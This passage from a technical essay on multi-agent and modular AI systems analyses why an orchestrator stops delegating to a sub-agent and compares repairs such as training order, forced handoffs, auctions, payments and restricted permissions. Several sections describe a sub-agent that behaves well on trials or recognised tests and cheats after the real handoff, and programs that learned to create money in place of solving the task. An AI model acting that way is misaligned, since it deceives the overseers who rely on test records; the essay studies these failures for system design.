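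The matching game can reproduce the effect. Suppose A and B are copies of one model and the developers tell neither which of them acts first. The copies share one information set, so under EDT a change in one is a change in both. "Both left" is not an equilibrium, because switching both copies to right raises the payoff from 1 to 2, and "both right" is the only equilibrium. If the developers tell each copy its position but do not tell the second what the first did, the copies have separate information sets. A change in one then no longer implies a change in the other, and "both left" becomes an equilibrium. If the developers also tell the second copy what the first chose, the system has perfect recall, and only "both right" passes the EDT-Nash test.

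Choosing which information to pass on is also difficult. Suppose developers can split information sets only a fixed number of times, for example because each extra distinction makes the system harder to train. Berker and colleagues prove that finding the most valuable splits is NP-hard, even for someone who can look up the best payoff of any resulting system.

If the modules have different goals, memory can also prevent a handoff that would have benefited both. In another of their examples, a customer, A, decides whether to hand off to an investment bot, B. B first handles a trial task and, if it behaves well, moves on to the real one. B gets 2 for behaving well both times, 3 for behaving well on the trial and then cheating, and 0 for cheating on the trial. If B cannot tell the trial from the real task, it must behave well with the same probability p in both. Its expected payoff is 2p² +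 3p(1 − p), which is highest when p is 1, so B always behaves well and A can safely hand off. If B can remember the trial, it will behave well there and cheat on the real task. A foresees this and keeps control, which leaves B with 0 and A with only a small fraction of what the handoff would have earned it.

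## Training orders and forced handoffs that repair the chain

If a later module behaves badly because it has had too little practice, developers can change the order in which the modules train or the runs they train on. These changes correct the bad behavior and the low expectations based on it, but they don't fix permanent errors or conflicting goals.

### Training the last module first

In the running example, the developers first train B alone on tasks that A could hand off. The average payoff is 2q, where q is the probability that B acts well. Its slope in q is 2 however rarely A hands off, so gradient ascent raises q to 1. The developers then fix B and train A. The slope in A's handoff probability p is 2q − 1, which is now 1, so p also rises to 1 and the system's average payoff rises to 2.

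The opposite order, training A first, fails when the starting point is (0.2, 0.2). While q stays at 0.2, A's slope is −0.6, so p falls to 0 and B then gets no practice.

In a longer chain, the developers train the last module, then the one before it, and so on back to the first. This is backward induction by training instead of calculation. Bagnell, Kakade and colleagues (2003), in *Policy Search by Dynamic Programming*, turned the idea into an algorithm for a decision maker that acts T times and has a separate policy for each step. Each step can stand for a module. Starting with the last step, the algorithm does the following:

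- It draws situations from a "base distribution", the developers' estimate of how often a good system would meet each situation at that step.
- It tries candidate policies for the step in those situations, while the policies it has already trained make all the later choices.
- It keeps the candidate with the highest average payoff.

The method is slow because every training run has to continue to the end of the chain. With ten modules, one run per module takes 1 + 2 + ... + 10 = 55 module calls. A joint run in which every module acts gives all ten some practice in 10 calls. The stages also have to wait for one another.

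### How errors add up

Suppose each module ends training within ε of the best candidate, on average over its training situations. Bagnell and colleagues prove that the finished system falls short of any reference plan built from the same candidates by at most

Tε + Td,

with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Here d measures how far the base distributions are from the situations the reference plan would produce. To find it, one adds up the differences in probability over all situations at each step and averages the totals over the steps.

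The proof starts with the reference plan and replaces its policies with the trained ones, from the last step to the first. At each replacement, the earlier steps still follow the reference plan and the later steps already use trained policies. Training compared candidates under these same later policies, so each replacement lowers performance by at most ε, plus a penalty if the training situations differed from those the reference plan produces.

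In the running example, payoffs go up to 2, so the penalty doubles. If B ends 0.1 below its best and A 0.05 below, the system's payoff is at least 1.85, provided B trained on the right mix of tasks. But suppose B trained on equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, and the best plan would send it 80% hard ones. The two probabilities differ by 0.3 each, or 0.6 in total, so the bound allows a further loss of 1.2. The actual loss may be zero if B handles both kinds well. According to a result of Kakade's that the paper cites, the worst-case loss depends on d as strongly as the bound implies.

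Lambert and colleagues' bound for ten modules also adds up small shortfalls, but it requires each module to be nearly optimal at every decision point. Here the modules only need to perform well on average over the training situations, and developers can measure that average. The number of training runs depends on the length of the chain, the precision required and the flexibility of the policies, but not on the number of different situations.

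### Choosing what the later modules practise on

The base distribution can determine whether the method works. In an earlier example, B could not see the type of a request and always took the action for a type that made up 1% of requests, although another type made up half. If the developers train B on what A currently hands off, B receives only the rare type and the system's average stays at 1.01. If they train it on all requests, B switches to the action for the common type, A learns to hand off that type, and the average rises to 1.5.

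The matching game gives a similar result. The modules score 1 if both choose left, 2 if both choose right and 0 if they differ. B learns to choose right if A chose right in more than a third of B's training runs, so training B on an equal mix of A's choices leads to both choosing right. If B trained on recordings from a chain stuck at "both left", it would only learn to choose left again.

Finding the best plan for a forgetful system is NP-hard. Bagnell and colleagues explain that their simple algorithm takes a base distribution as an input. If that distribution comes from the best plan, the algorithm finds an optimal plan in polynomial time, but developers are not given this distribution.

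Developers can train the chain on a rough guess of the situations it will meet, record the situations it actually produces, and train again on those. This never lowers the payoff. Bagnell and colleagues tried it in three mazes where a robot sees only the openings around it and so confuses some squares. In one maze, the total number of steps to the goal from all starting squares fell from 55 to 48, compared with 39 for a robot with unlimited memory. In the other two, the total stayed at 21 and 412. This retraining cannot fix a chain in which A never hands off, because the recordings contain nothing for B to train on.

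One of the mazes, a hallway whose middle squares all look alike, also shows why each step needs its own policy. The goal is between the two ends. A robot with one fixed rule for the middle squares never reaches the goal from some starting points. A robot with a policy for each step can reach it from both sides by traveling right for a while and then left. Copies of one model with the same prompt share one policy, like the first robot. Training the last copy changes all the others too, so the guarantee does not apply unless each copy receives its position in the chain as input.

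### Forcing some handoffs

Developers can also train both modules together and override A in a small share of runs. Suppose they set a floor of 5% on p and begin at (0.2, 0.2), the starting point from which the system got stuck before. Let one unit of training time be the time in which a slope of 1 raises a probability by 1.

As before, p falls at first. It reaches the floor after about 0.3 units, when q is 0.27. B's slope is then 2 × 0.05 = 0.1, so q keeps rising and passes one half after another 2.3 units. A's slope then turns positive, and both probabilities reach 1 about two units later.

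While the system waits at the floor, it loses p(1 − 2q) per episode compared with keeping control. This loss is at most 0.05 × 0.46, or about 0.023, and shrinks to zero as q approaches one half. After recovery, the system gains one point per episode.

A lower floor does not reduce the total loss over the wait. It makes the loss per episode smaller but the wait proportionally longer, so if q is q₀ when the wait begins, the total loss is ½(½ − q₀)² whatever the floor is. A floor of 1% lengthens the wait from 2.3 units to 11 and leaves the total loss almost unchanged.

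Forced handoffs also correct A's estimate of B when A underestimates a good B. In the earlier example of a self-confirming equilibrium, A needed two good results from B before it would hand off. With a 5% floor, two handoffs take 40 runs on average. Developers who train B first may also need to force a few handoffs when they then train A, because if A never hands off, no runs show B's improvement.

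Forcing handoffs is wasteful or dangerous in some systems. If B cannot improve beyond 0.27, the floor lowers the average reward by 0.023 per episode while it stays in place. If B's bad action is worth −18, as in the deleted-files example, the same floor lowers it by about 0.68 per episode, so the developers should force handoffs only in a simulation. Floors also weaken quickly along a chain. A module that acts only after three forced handoffs in a row, each with a probability of 5%, acts in only one run in 8,000. In the matching game, a 5% floor has no effect because B does better to choose left until A chooses right more than a third of the time.

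The bonus for creating sub-agents in *Kimi K2.5* has a similar purpose, but a bonus works only if it is larger than what A loses by handing off. By contrast, a floor on handoffs gives B practice no matter how badly B performs.

### Starting runs at a later module

Developers can start some runs at B's decision point instead of waiting for A to hand off control, as Bagnell and colleagues do when they draw situations from the base distribution. With a minimum handoff rate of 5%, B gets 100 practice tasks from 2,000 full runs. Starting at B's decision point provides the same number in 100 runs, and no user receives a worse answer in the meantime.

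The table compares the methods in the two-probability model, always from (0.2, 0.2). "Joint" means that A and B learn at the same time.

| Training | Final payoff | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 1 | gets stuck after 0.4 |
| A first, then B on A's handoffs | 1 | gets stuck after 0.3 |
| Joint, with a 5% floor | 2 | 4.6 |
| B first by direct starts, then A | 2 | 1.2 |
| Joint, with direct starts for B | 2 | 1.1 |

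Direct starts are much faster than forced handoffs, but their inputs may be unrealistic. When developers write the practice tasks, the tasks are probably clearer than A's instructions, whereas forced handoffs produce real instructions. It would be sensible to combine the two methods by forcing a modest number of handoffs, saving the messages A sends, and starting B from them many times. Developers would have to collect new messages as A's instructions change during training.

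### Joint training from several starting points

Joint training on the final outcome has no guarantee of this kind, and from (0.2, 0.2) it stops at a payoff of 1.

Training from several starting points can help. Training gets stuck when p + q starts below one half, which is true of one eighth of all starting pairs. If developers draw three starts independently and uniformly, the chance that all three get stuck is 1 in 512. But language-model modules usually start from the same pretrained model, so different random seeds may all begin near (0.2, 0.2) and all fail. Seeds do matter in some systems, such as the one in *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026), where several otherwise identical agents learn together and the seed determines which agent drifts towards which role.

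More starts may not be enough, even when they are fully random. Tewolde and colleagues ran each gradient and regret-matching method from 12 random starts on every benchmark problem, and also constructed a family of problems in which random starts usually fail. The payoff is (xᵏ − ε)²/ε, where x is the probability of an action and xᵏ can be read as the chance that k copies in a row all take it. With ε = 0.1, the payoff is 8.1 at x = 1 but only 0.1 at x = 0, and the methods converge to x = 0 from any start below the kth root of 0.1. This range includes 10% of random starts when k is 1, 79% when k is 10 and 98% when k is 100. When k is 100, a set of 12 random starts has about a three in four chance of failing entirely.

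Developers can also change both modules at once. Switching from "keep control, act badly" to "hand off, act well" raises the payoff from 1 to 2, but the change has to be large. If the probabilities of handing off and acting well rise together from 0 to s, the payoff is 1 − s + 2s², which falls to 0.875 at s = 0.25 and returns to 1 only at s = 0.5. Developers would therefore have to test combinations of complete alternative policies. With five modules and four candidate policies for each, including the current one, there are 15 ways to change one module, 90 ways to change two and 1,023 ways to change one or more.

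This search is unnecessary in the running example, because B's fault is visible when B acts alone. The search is more useful in the matching game, where each module's choice is right given the other's. There seems to be no published test of the method on language-model systems.

### When a partner's exploration hides a good handoff

Suppose B has four possible actions, only one of them good, and is still choosing among them at random. A handoff then earns 0.5 on average. If A learns from these averages, it will keep control and earn 1, although handing off would earn 2 if B took the good action.

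Researchers in cooperative multi-agent learning call this fault relative overgeneralisation. *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a problem in which agents that learn in isolation undervalue the best joint action and settle for a worse one. It can stop handoffs even if B would soon have learned the good action, because A estimates the handoff's value from B's behaviour while B is still searching.

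One remedy is optimism, which means judging an action by the best result it could lead to instead of the average. The paper's method, MaxMax Q-learning, repeatedly samples possible next situations and learns from those with the highest estimated value. In the example, ten handoffs would have a 94% chance of including at least one success. After a success, an optimistic A would value a handoff at 2 and keep using B, which gives B time to learn.

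Optimism fails when B's errors are permanent. If B will always act well only a quarter of the time, A is just as likely to get an early success as it would be if B were going to improve, and it will keep handing off for an average reward of 0.5 when it could get 1 by not handing off. Developers could reduce the optimism as training proceeds, so that A's handoffs eventually depend on B's average performance.

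### Freezing the later modules

Freezing the later modules while the first module, A, learns gives A a stable successor, B, to learn about. This helps when B is already good but A has learned to avoid it or has not yet learned to use it. If B performs well in less than half of cases, A can only learn to avoid it more consistently.

*Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026) describes a system whose sub-agent is well suited to freezing. The sub-agent has its own policy and generates training data by playing against itself, so it doesn't need to learn from the language model. The language model, however, needs a way to read the sub-agent's internal representations. The developers first train only a small network that translates these representations into a form the language model can use. They then train the language model and this network together by reinforcement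 learning, keeping the sub-agent frozen in both stages.

According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, freezing the sub-agents is the most common way to train an orchestrator and takes the fewest resources. The survey compares this with two methods that update every agent. If all agents share one baseline for judging results, training is unstable unless developers normalise each agent's signal separately. Giving each agent its own training process means the system can learn more, but this method takes the most engineering.

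### Separate and alternating training in language-model systems

Training modules apart from one another can leave them unable to work together. *Stronger-MAS* (2025) tested this on a path-planning task with a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, in two roles, one that writes code and one that uses tools:

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single agent, without this training | 5% |
| Tool agent, trained and tested alone | 11% |
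| Code agent, trained and tested alone | 14.5% |
| The two separately trained agents together | 16% |
| The two agents after joint training | 96% |

When the researchers swapped the two jointly trained agents' roles, accuracy fell to 6%. Each agent had practised solving the task alone and never saw its partner's work. The drop therefore supports the condition in Bagnell and colleagues' bound that modules should practise on the inputs they will receive, and it is not evidence against training the last module first. The gap is probably larger than usual because it comes from one task and a very small model.

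Alternating training updates one module at a time while the others stay fixed. *Bridging the Capability Gap* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a planner that divides a task into subgoals and an executor that turns them into tool calls. To train the planner, the researchers have it propose 15 sets of subgoals for each task. They measure how much probability the executor gives to the correct tool calls after each set, then train the planner to prefer the set with the highest probability to the one with the lowest. To train the executor, they have it practise on the planner's subgoals, and a stronger model corrects its mistakes before it learns from them.

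Two rounds of this raised the average score on three unfamiliar tasks, compared with separate training:

| Base model | Separate training | Alternating training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 49.6 | 52.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 49.2 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.1 | 60.4 |

A third round added little. Giving the separately trained system the same number of training passes did not consistently improve it on one web-shopping task, so extra training alone does not seem to explain the gain there. Most of the benefit came from the planner's turn in training. Leaving it out lowered scores on two web tasks by 2.6 points on average, compared with 0.6 for leaving out the executor's turn.

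The paper also argues that no turn lowers the expected reward, so the reward converges to a finite limit. This assumes that subgoals which make the correct calls more probable also earn a higher reward. Even if they do, the limit need not be the best plan. For example, alternating training that starts at "keep control, act badly" never lowers the payoff, but the payoff stays at 1. Starting from (0.2, 0.2), the result depends on which component trains first. If A trains first until it stops improving, it stops handing off. If B trains first, on the 20% of runs that reach it, q rises to 1 and A then learns to hand off. This problem does not arise in Zhu, Shi and colleagues' system, because the planner always passes its subgoals to the executor.

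### Joint training in language-model systems

In *Multi-Agent Deep Research*, Hong, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a main agent and a sub-agent as separate models. The main agent plans and can delegate, and the sub-agent searches the web and reads pages. Both first learned the required answer format on simple questions, then trained on harder ones in a second stage. Throughout that stage, training both agents gave better results on all three benchmarks than training only the main agent. A single agent earned the lowest training rewards, but it also had 32 GPUs instead of 64. The paper presents these results as curves without exact scores.

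The sub-agent's reward was based 40% on the correctness of the final answer, 50% on another model's grade for the subtask and 10% on correct format. Hong and colleagues call the balance between the first two crucial. A sub-agent loses reward for the main agent's mistakes if the final answer has too much weight, but it may learn to earn high grades without helping the system if the grade has too much. The sub-agent still learns only when the main agent calls it. The training method copies or drops sub-agent records so that every run has eight, but a run without a handoff has no records to copy.

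*From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) compares frozen and joint training from the same starting model, with accuracy on BrowseComp:

| Training | Accuracy | Helpful reports | Harmful reports | Critical steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 72.5% | 27.1% | 12.9% | 403 |
| Main agent only, sub-agents frozen | 70.4% | 27.4% | 11.2% | 422 |
| Joint, same credit for all | 71.0% | 21.2% | 13.8% | 323 |
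| Joint, credit adjusted for each report | 73.5% | 31.5% | 9.9% | 244 |

In the last version, another model labels each sub-agent's report as helpful, harmful or neutral, using the correct answer and the evidence the sub-agent found. A helpful report cannot lower the sub-agent's chance of acting the same way again, even if the system's final answer was wrong, and a harmful report cannot raise it, even if the answer was right. Labels with less than 80% confidence are treated as neutral, and neutral reports get the same credit as the whole system.

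When every agent got the same credit, the share of helpful reports fell by six points, which supports the Kimi team's worry that a final answer is a poor guide to which sub-agents did well. So joint training can make a successor worse. The accuracy differences are less certain, since chance could produce a gap of a point or two on BrowseComp's 1,266 questions. The judge's labels also guided the training in the last row, so some of the improvement in labels there is expected. The method also needs tasks with known answers.

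The same paper provides evidence that training can make handoffs worthwhile. With the base model, Ling-3-Flash, allowing sub-agents changed accuracy on BrowseComp from 59% to 58%, so an orchestrator that tried delegation only at this stage would have had a reason to give it up. After the full training, which included practice on example runs before reinforcement learning, allowing sub-agents raised accuracy from 66.5% to 73.5%.

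Neither study began with an orchestrator that had stopped delegating, so they do not show that joint training can make one delegate again. It is also unclear how well any of these systems would work with a different number of sub-agents than they were trained with, which the orchestration survey lists as an open problem.

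## Payments, binding commitments and redrawn boundaries between modules

A module that loses reward by handing off a task has no incentive to do so, however well it is trained. Suppose developers reward A only for its own output. A gets 1 if it finishes the task and 0 if it hands off, while B gets 2 for acting well. A will keep control even if B is perfect and A predicts this correctly. The developers have to change the incentives, for instance by letting B pay A for the task.

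### Paying the module that hands off

In this example, A gains from any price above 1 and B gains from any price below 2. At a price of 1.5, A hands off and gets 1.5 instead of 1, B keeps 0.5 instead of getting nothing, and the system gets 2. (The payments are entries in the modules' reward accounts and need not involve money.)

If B acts well with probability q, the task is worth 2q to B, so the two can agree on a price only if q is above one half. A should use the same threshold when the modules share a payoff, but with payments it doesn't have to estimate q. If B's estimate of its own reliability is accurate, an offer above 1 is enough to show that q is above one half.

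Holland's *Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm* (1985) used such payments in programs made of many simple rules, which respond to messages by posting new ones. Each rule has a strength and bids a fraction of it for the right to act. The highest bidders act, and each pays its bid to the rules whose messages it responded to. A rule with a strength of 80 that bids one eighth of it pays 10, and it gains strength overall if later rules or the environment pay it more than 10. Reward moves back along a chain by one rule per run, so a rule ten steps before the reward gets its first share after about ten successful runs. To shorten this delay, Holland proposed a general rule that stays active throughout a plan. It collects a share of the reward at the end and pays the rule that started the plan on the next run.

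Eric Baum's Hayek machine added property rights. *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000) describes a version in which one small program at a time owns the whole task. Each program simulates its own actions, estimates the value of the result, and bids the lower of that estimate and its remaining wealth. The highest bidder pays the previous owner, acts, collects any reward and puts the task up for sale again. The owner can also bid, at no cost because it would be paying itself. In the running example, A would bid 1 for its own task, and B could take over only by offering more.

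This economy learned to copy stacks of up to 200 coloured blocks, while competing methods managed at most 8. Its success depended heavily on the payment rules. When Baum and Durdanovic let lower bidders sometimes win, the system never solved problems with more than 6 blocks. When programs could create money, they learned to do that instead of solving the task.

### Auctions with truthful bids

Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a particular kind of auction can lead to the best plan. The auction takes place at every step of the task:

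1. Each module that could act next bids for the task in its current state.
2. The highest bidder takes control and pays the second-highest bid.
3. It does its work and collects any reward for that step.
4. It sells the result in the next auction and receives the highest bid there.

A truthful bid is the total reward the system can expect if the bidding module acts now and the best available module acts at every later step. If all bids are truthful, the right module always wins, and the system follows the best plan.

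Modules have a reason to bid truthfully because the winner's bid does not set the price it pays. Suppose the task is worth 2 to B and its best rival bids 1.6. B pays 1.6 whether it bids 1.7 or 10, and if it bids less than 1.6 it misses a profit of 0.4. The task's value to B also depends on later bids, so truthful bidding is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no module can gain by bidding differently if all the others bid truthfully. When the number of steps is limited, it is the only equilibrium left after repeated removal of weakly dominated bids.

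Other equilibria can give the task to the worse module. Suppose a task is worth 1 to one module and 2 to another, but the first bids 100 and the second bids 0. The first wins and pays nothing. The second would have to pay 100 to win, so neither gains by changing its bid alone.

Chang and colleagues' remedy is to give every module an identical copy. In their experiments, copies share a bidding policy, so a module that overbids at 100 will usually face a bid close to 100 from its copy and take a heavy loss if it wins. Without copies, the seller may also receive more than the buyer pays, and a careless high bid inflates the prices that earlier modules expect.

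One experiment used a row of six positions with a reward of 0.8 at the right-hand end. One module moved the system left and another moved it right. Without copies of these modules, the system failed to learn the direct route. Under two of the three payment rules, bids far from the reward fell almost to zero. Under the third, where buyers and sellers could face different prices, the module for moving left outbid the one for moving right. The system learned fastest when it had copies and the seller received exactly the second-highest bid. The auctions also worked on the harder problem of restoring rotated and shifted images of digits so that a fixed classifier could read them, with an average score of 0.93 out of 1.

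### Auctions between language models

Identical copies are unattractive when different companies own the modules. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the winning bidder then pays everything the task is worth to it, so it has no reason to take part. Having B as the only bidder is also a problem, because B can offer A almost nothing, and A will then finish the task itself for a reward of 1.

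Gemp and colleagues tested this on a simulated network of translators, where translating French to English cost $0.50 directly and $0.02 through Spanish. With one translator on each link, buyers paid so little that earlier translators could not cover their costs, and the market collapsed unless the platform subsidised it. Two competitors per link, with slightly different costs, prevented this under two of the four bidding methods, and four competitors prevented it under all of them. Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues (2026) prove a related result in *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets*. In single auctions where winners pay their own bids, the possible loss shrinks towards zero as more than one bidder comes close to the best achievable value.

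Gemp and colleagues then built markets of language models. Since such models are poor judges of their own chances of success, each module had a small trained network to set its bids, while the language models themselves stayed frozen. The table compares these markets with a single controller, giving success rates and costs in US cents per task:

| Task | Controller, same model | Market | Controller, larger model |
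|---|---|---|---|
| News Market (research across separate document collections) | 48.4%, 0.035¢ | 73.4%, 0.102¢ | 78.8%, 1.060¢ |
| HotpotQA (questions that need two sources) | 84.8%, 0.042¢ | 85.0%, 0.344¢ | 91.2%, 1.677¢ |

The market was good value on the first task, but on the second it cost eight times as much as a controller with the same model and was no more accurate. Most of that cost came from a language model that rates how relevant each module is. Because this assessor is central, these markets are not fully decentralised. Some of the gain may also come from training, since the bidding networks were trained on the tasks while the controllers relied on prompts. With a different bidding method, the market's success rate on the first task was only 40%.

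An auction does not necessarily bring an unreached module into use. If B would act badly, its truthful bid is 0, and A keeps control as before. *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by setting each new agent's bid slightly above the highest competing bid the first time it is eligible to act, so the agent wins that auction and gets at least one trial, much like a forced handoff in training.

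In the experiments, agents that lose too much money disappear, and successful ones produce variants with slightly different prompts. On a financial research test, the full system averaged 52.5%, compared with 48.0% without auctions and 26.0% without new agents to replace failed ones. Trying new agents therefore seems to have mattered more than the auctions. On mathematics problems, the paper's main figure of 57.0% comes from the best run. The average was 43.9%, below the 51.9% scored by a single agent without the restrictions placed on the market's agents.

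### Payments when the modules want different things

In the earlier example of conflicting goals, A gets 2 from B's good action and 0 from its bad one, while B gets 1 from the good action and 3 from the bad one. Suppose B gets nothing if A keeps control. A would have to pay B at least 2 to make the good action as attractive as the bad one, which would leave A with nothing, so A does better by keeping control and getting 1. If the bad action were worth only 1.5 to B, a payment slightly above 0.5 would be enough, and A would keep almost 1.5.

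But B could also pay A 1.5 for control, take the bad action and keep the other 1.5. Both modules would gain, but a user who wanted what A originally wanted would get 0. Payments can therefore cause a handoff that should not happen.

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, study contracts that transfer reward between agents based on their actions. One agent proposes a contract, and any other agent can veto it. If everyone can observe the situation and the range of possible contracts is wide enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium maximises the agents' total reward. In the conflict example, both of B's actions give a total of 3, so either is consistent with the theorem. If the bad action were worth 4 to B, B would take it in every such equilibrium. These contracts are therefore reliable only if the modules' total reward measures what developers want from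 the system.

A often sees only the outcome of B's work, which makes payments more expensive. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which careful work costs the agent 0.8 and succeeds 90% of the time, while careless work is free and succeeds 10% of the time. Success is worth 14/9, or about 1.56, to the agent's employer. At a payment of 1 per success, careful work earns the agent 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1, the same as careless work. This is the lowest payment that secures careful work. It costs the employer 0.9 on average, more than the 0.8 the effort costs the agent, but the employer's net gain rises to 0.5, from about 0.16 with careless work and no payment.

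For longer tasks, Ivanov and colleagues alternate between finding the agent's best response to the current payments and finding the best payments given how the agent responds. In a task of T steps, this reaches a subgame-perfect equilibrium in at most T + 1 rounds.

### Removing an action in advance

Developers can also fix B's choice before A makes its own. If they remove B's bad action, a handoff is certain to be worth 2, so A's best choice is to hand off. This works even if B would have preferred the bad action, as long as A knows about the restriction. Developers could remove the action by taking away a tool, denying a permission or replacing B with a fixed program.

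Removing only the most harmful actions can be enough. In the earlier example, B might delete a customer's files, so an error was worth −18 and A could tolerate an error rate of only 5%. If B has no permission to delete files and its errors are worth 0, A can tolerate an error rate of up to 50%.

A restriction lowers the expected value of a handoff if B may learn something that makes the removed action the right one. Suppose this happens with probability r, and the permitted action is then worth 0. The handoff's expected value is 2(1 − r), compared with 2 for an unrestricted B that always chooses correctly, so the restriction reduces it by 2r.

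| Probability that the removed action is right | Value of a restricted handoff | A's best choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | hand off |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | hand off |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | hand off |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | keep control |

When r is 0.1, the restriction is worthwhile if an unrestricted B would choose correctly less than 90% of the time, but when r is 0.6, the restriction itself gives A a reason to keep control. Developers can reduce the loss from the restriction by letting B return the task to A when the permitted action no longer fits. If A can still earn 1 at that point, the handoff is worth 1.9 when r is 0.1.

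Modules with different goals may not agree to such restrictions. Christoffersen and colleagues discuss a game in which agents eat apples that grow only if somebody cleans a river. A selfish agent would not bind itself to clean, because cleaning brings it no direct benefit, but it might accept a contract that pays it for cleaning. A developer who controls B can restrict it without its consent.

### Test records and simulation

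If B is reliable but A underestimates it, developers can show A test results. In the earlier example, A estimated B's reliability at 1/3, as if A had seen B succeed once and fail twice. If B then succeeds in 18 of 20 tests on the kind of task A would send, the estimate rises to 19/23, or about 0.83, and a handoff seems to be worth 1.65. Asking B to rate itself would be less useful because language models predict their own success poorly.

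If A's expectations about B are wrong because A has never tried B, or because B has improved since A last used it, test records can correct them. If B would act badly, accurate records confirm that A should keep control. They also help the developer see that B needs repair, but the developer still has to repair it.

For the same reason, a record does not resolve a conflict of goals. B still prefers the action that A regards as bad, and an accurate record only makes A more certain of this. The record may also be misleading. If B can recognise a test, it can act well during the test and badly after the real handoff, so A would get 0 instead of 1 if it trusted the record.

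Simulation can change B's behaviour if B can't tell it from a real handoff. Suppose A hands off only if a simulated B acts well. B gets 1 for the good action, 3 for the bad one and 0 if A keeps control. Since the two situations look the same to B, it acts well with the same probability p in both, and its expected payoff is

p × [p + 3(1 − p)] = 3p − 2p².

If B acts well with probability p and must pass one simulation, its expected payoff is p(3 − 2p), which is highest at p = 0.75. If it must pass two independent simulations, its expected payoff is p²(3 − 2p), which is highest at p = 1, so B always acts well. This calculation is an inference from the theory, but it fits earlier work on trust games that Berker and colleagues cite, in which everyone can benefit when others can simulate a player. The simulations don't change B's goals, and the effect disappears if B learns to recognise them.

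A could also let B do the work on a copy of the files, inspect the result and use it only if it is good. If A can always recognise a good result, this is worth 2q + (1 − q) = 1 + q, minus the cost of running B. When B succeeds 40% of the time, A gets 1.4 before that cost, compared with 0.8 from a simple handoff. This method helps with real errors as well as false expectations. It can also work when goals differ, because B gains nothing from a bad result that A rejects. But it doesn't help if A can't judge B's work, or if the work has effects outside the copy.

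### Passing history along

If B acts badly because it lacks information that an earlier module had, the natural fix is to pass that information on to B. Berker and colleagues prove that forgetting can lower the value of a single decision maker's best plan only because of absentmindedness, as in the chain of identical copies, or chance, such as the random arrival of different requests.

A longer record can therefore raise the best payoff in the examples with three identical copies and with ten types of request. The matching game has no absentmindedness or chance, so a record doesn't change its best payoff. Telling B what A did only helps the modules avoid the worse equilibrium.

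A record also cannot supply information that no module ever had. In another of Berker and colleagues' examples, the best plan earns 2/3 if the player forgets, 3/2 if it remembers everything it once knew, and 2 if it can also see a chance event that was always hidden from it. To get that last half point, a developer would need a new source of information, such as another tool or a question to the user.

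Giving B more history reduces its errors only if they came from missing information, because history does not give B practice or change its goals. Partial improvements in memory can even create worse equilibria. A full record may also expose private data, so a developer may prefer to pass on only the facts that affect B's choice.

### Merging modules or giving them one objective

The agent form takes the boundaries between players as given. Conitzer (2019) argues in *Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence* that the designers of AI systems have to choose them. Self-driving cars that share data and software updates could count as parts of one large system, but an owner may still expect the car to put its occupants first. The boundary can also depend on the purpose. Cars could make selfish decisions while sharing all their data, or altruistic ones while sharing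 very little.

Developers can likewise merge two modules' goals without merging their memories or decisions. In the example at the start of this section, they could reward A for the system's result instead of A's own output. A would then hand off to a good B without any payment. In the conflict example, they could give B the same payoffs as A, and B would act well. If one developer controls both modules, this is simpler than an auction. Payments are more useful when the modules have different owners, or when a reward for the final result gives too little information about which module did well.

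Giving the modules a shared objective removes the conflict between them, but they can still get stuck at "keep control, act badly". Merging their decisions also removes that equilibrium, but a merged system that learns gradually from the same low starting probabilities can still end up there.

Conitzer also gives a reason not to impose one objective on everything. People may refuse to buy cars that don't put their occupants first. If so, cars that do could prevent more deaths overall, because more people would use the safer technology.

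### What the boundaries were meant to provide

Merging modules can remove the benefits that led developers to separate them, such as privacy. Conitzer notes that when two parts of a system share no information, or when designers erase a part's memory before it serves a new user, we may think of the result as several agents. A privacy rule can therefore require the boundary that causes the problem. Developers can still give the parts the same objective and a plan worked out in advance.

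Another benefit is specialisation. In Qi and colleagues' financial research market, each agent had only one tool, so they added a generalist with access to all of them. The generalist briefly multiplied into several variants but soon fell back to a single agent, while some groups of specialists grew to between five and eight agents. Qi and colleagues found that the specialists developed sharper rules for their narrow tasks. The evidence comes from one market and one kind of task, and the selection rules may have influenced the result.

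Separate modules can also be easier to change. *Modularity in Reinforcement Learning via Algorithmic Independence in Credit Assignment* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a restaurant where customers fall ill from bad meat, and the cook who adds the meat should change but not the one who heats the tortillas. In a three-step task where only the last correct action changed, a system trained through auctions adapted 13.9 times as efficiently as one trained with PPO, a standard method that adjusts a whole policy. The task was very small, so the advantage may differ in language-model systems.

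Clear boundaries also make testing easier. When control never reaches B, developers can still find its fault by calling it directly, but a merged system may give them no way to do this. Suppose a merged system loses some specialisation and earns 1.6. That is more than the 1 a stuck chain earns but less than the 2 a repaired chain earns, so it makes sense to first try repairs that keep the modules separate.

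### Matching repairs to causes

The table includes the training methods from the previous section. When several causes are present, a system may need more than one repair.

| Why A expects bad conduct | Repairs that address the cause | Changes that do not fix it alone |
|---|---|---|
| The expectation supports itself | Train B first or start runs at B; force some handoffs; remove B's bad action; plan both choices together. If B is already good, show A test records. | A shared objective; an ordinary auction; a longer history |
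| B has had poor training | Give B practice through direct starts, forced handoffs or a large enough bonus for delegating; guarantee new modules a trial | Test records, which only reveal the fault; payments to A |
| B has different goals | Give the modules one objective; pay B for good outcomes; remove the action that A regards as bad; check results before using them | More practice; accurate forecasts; a longer history |
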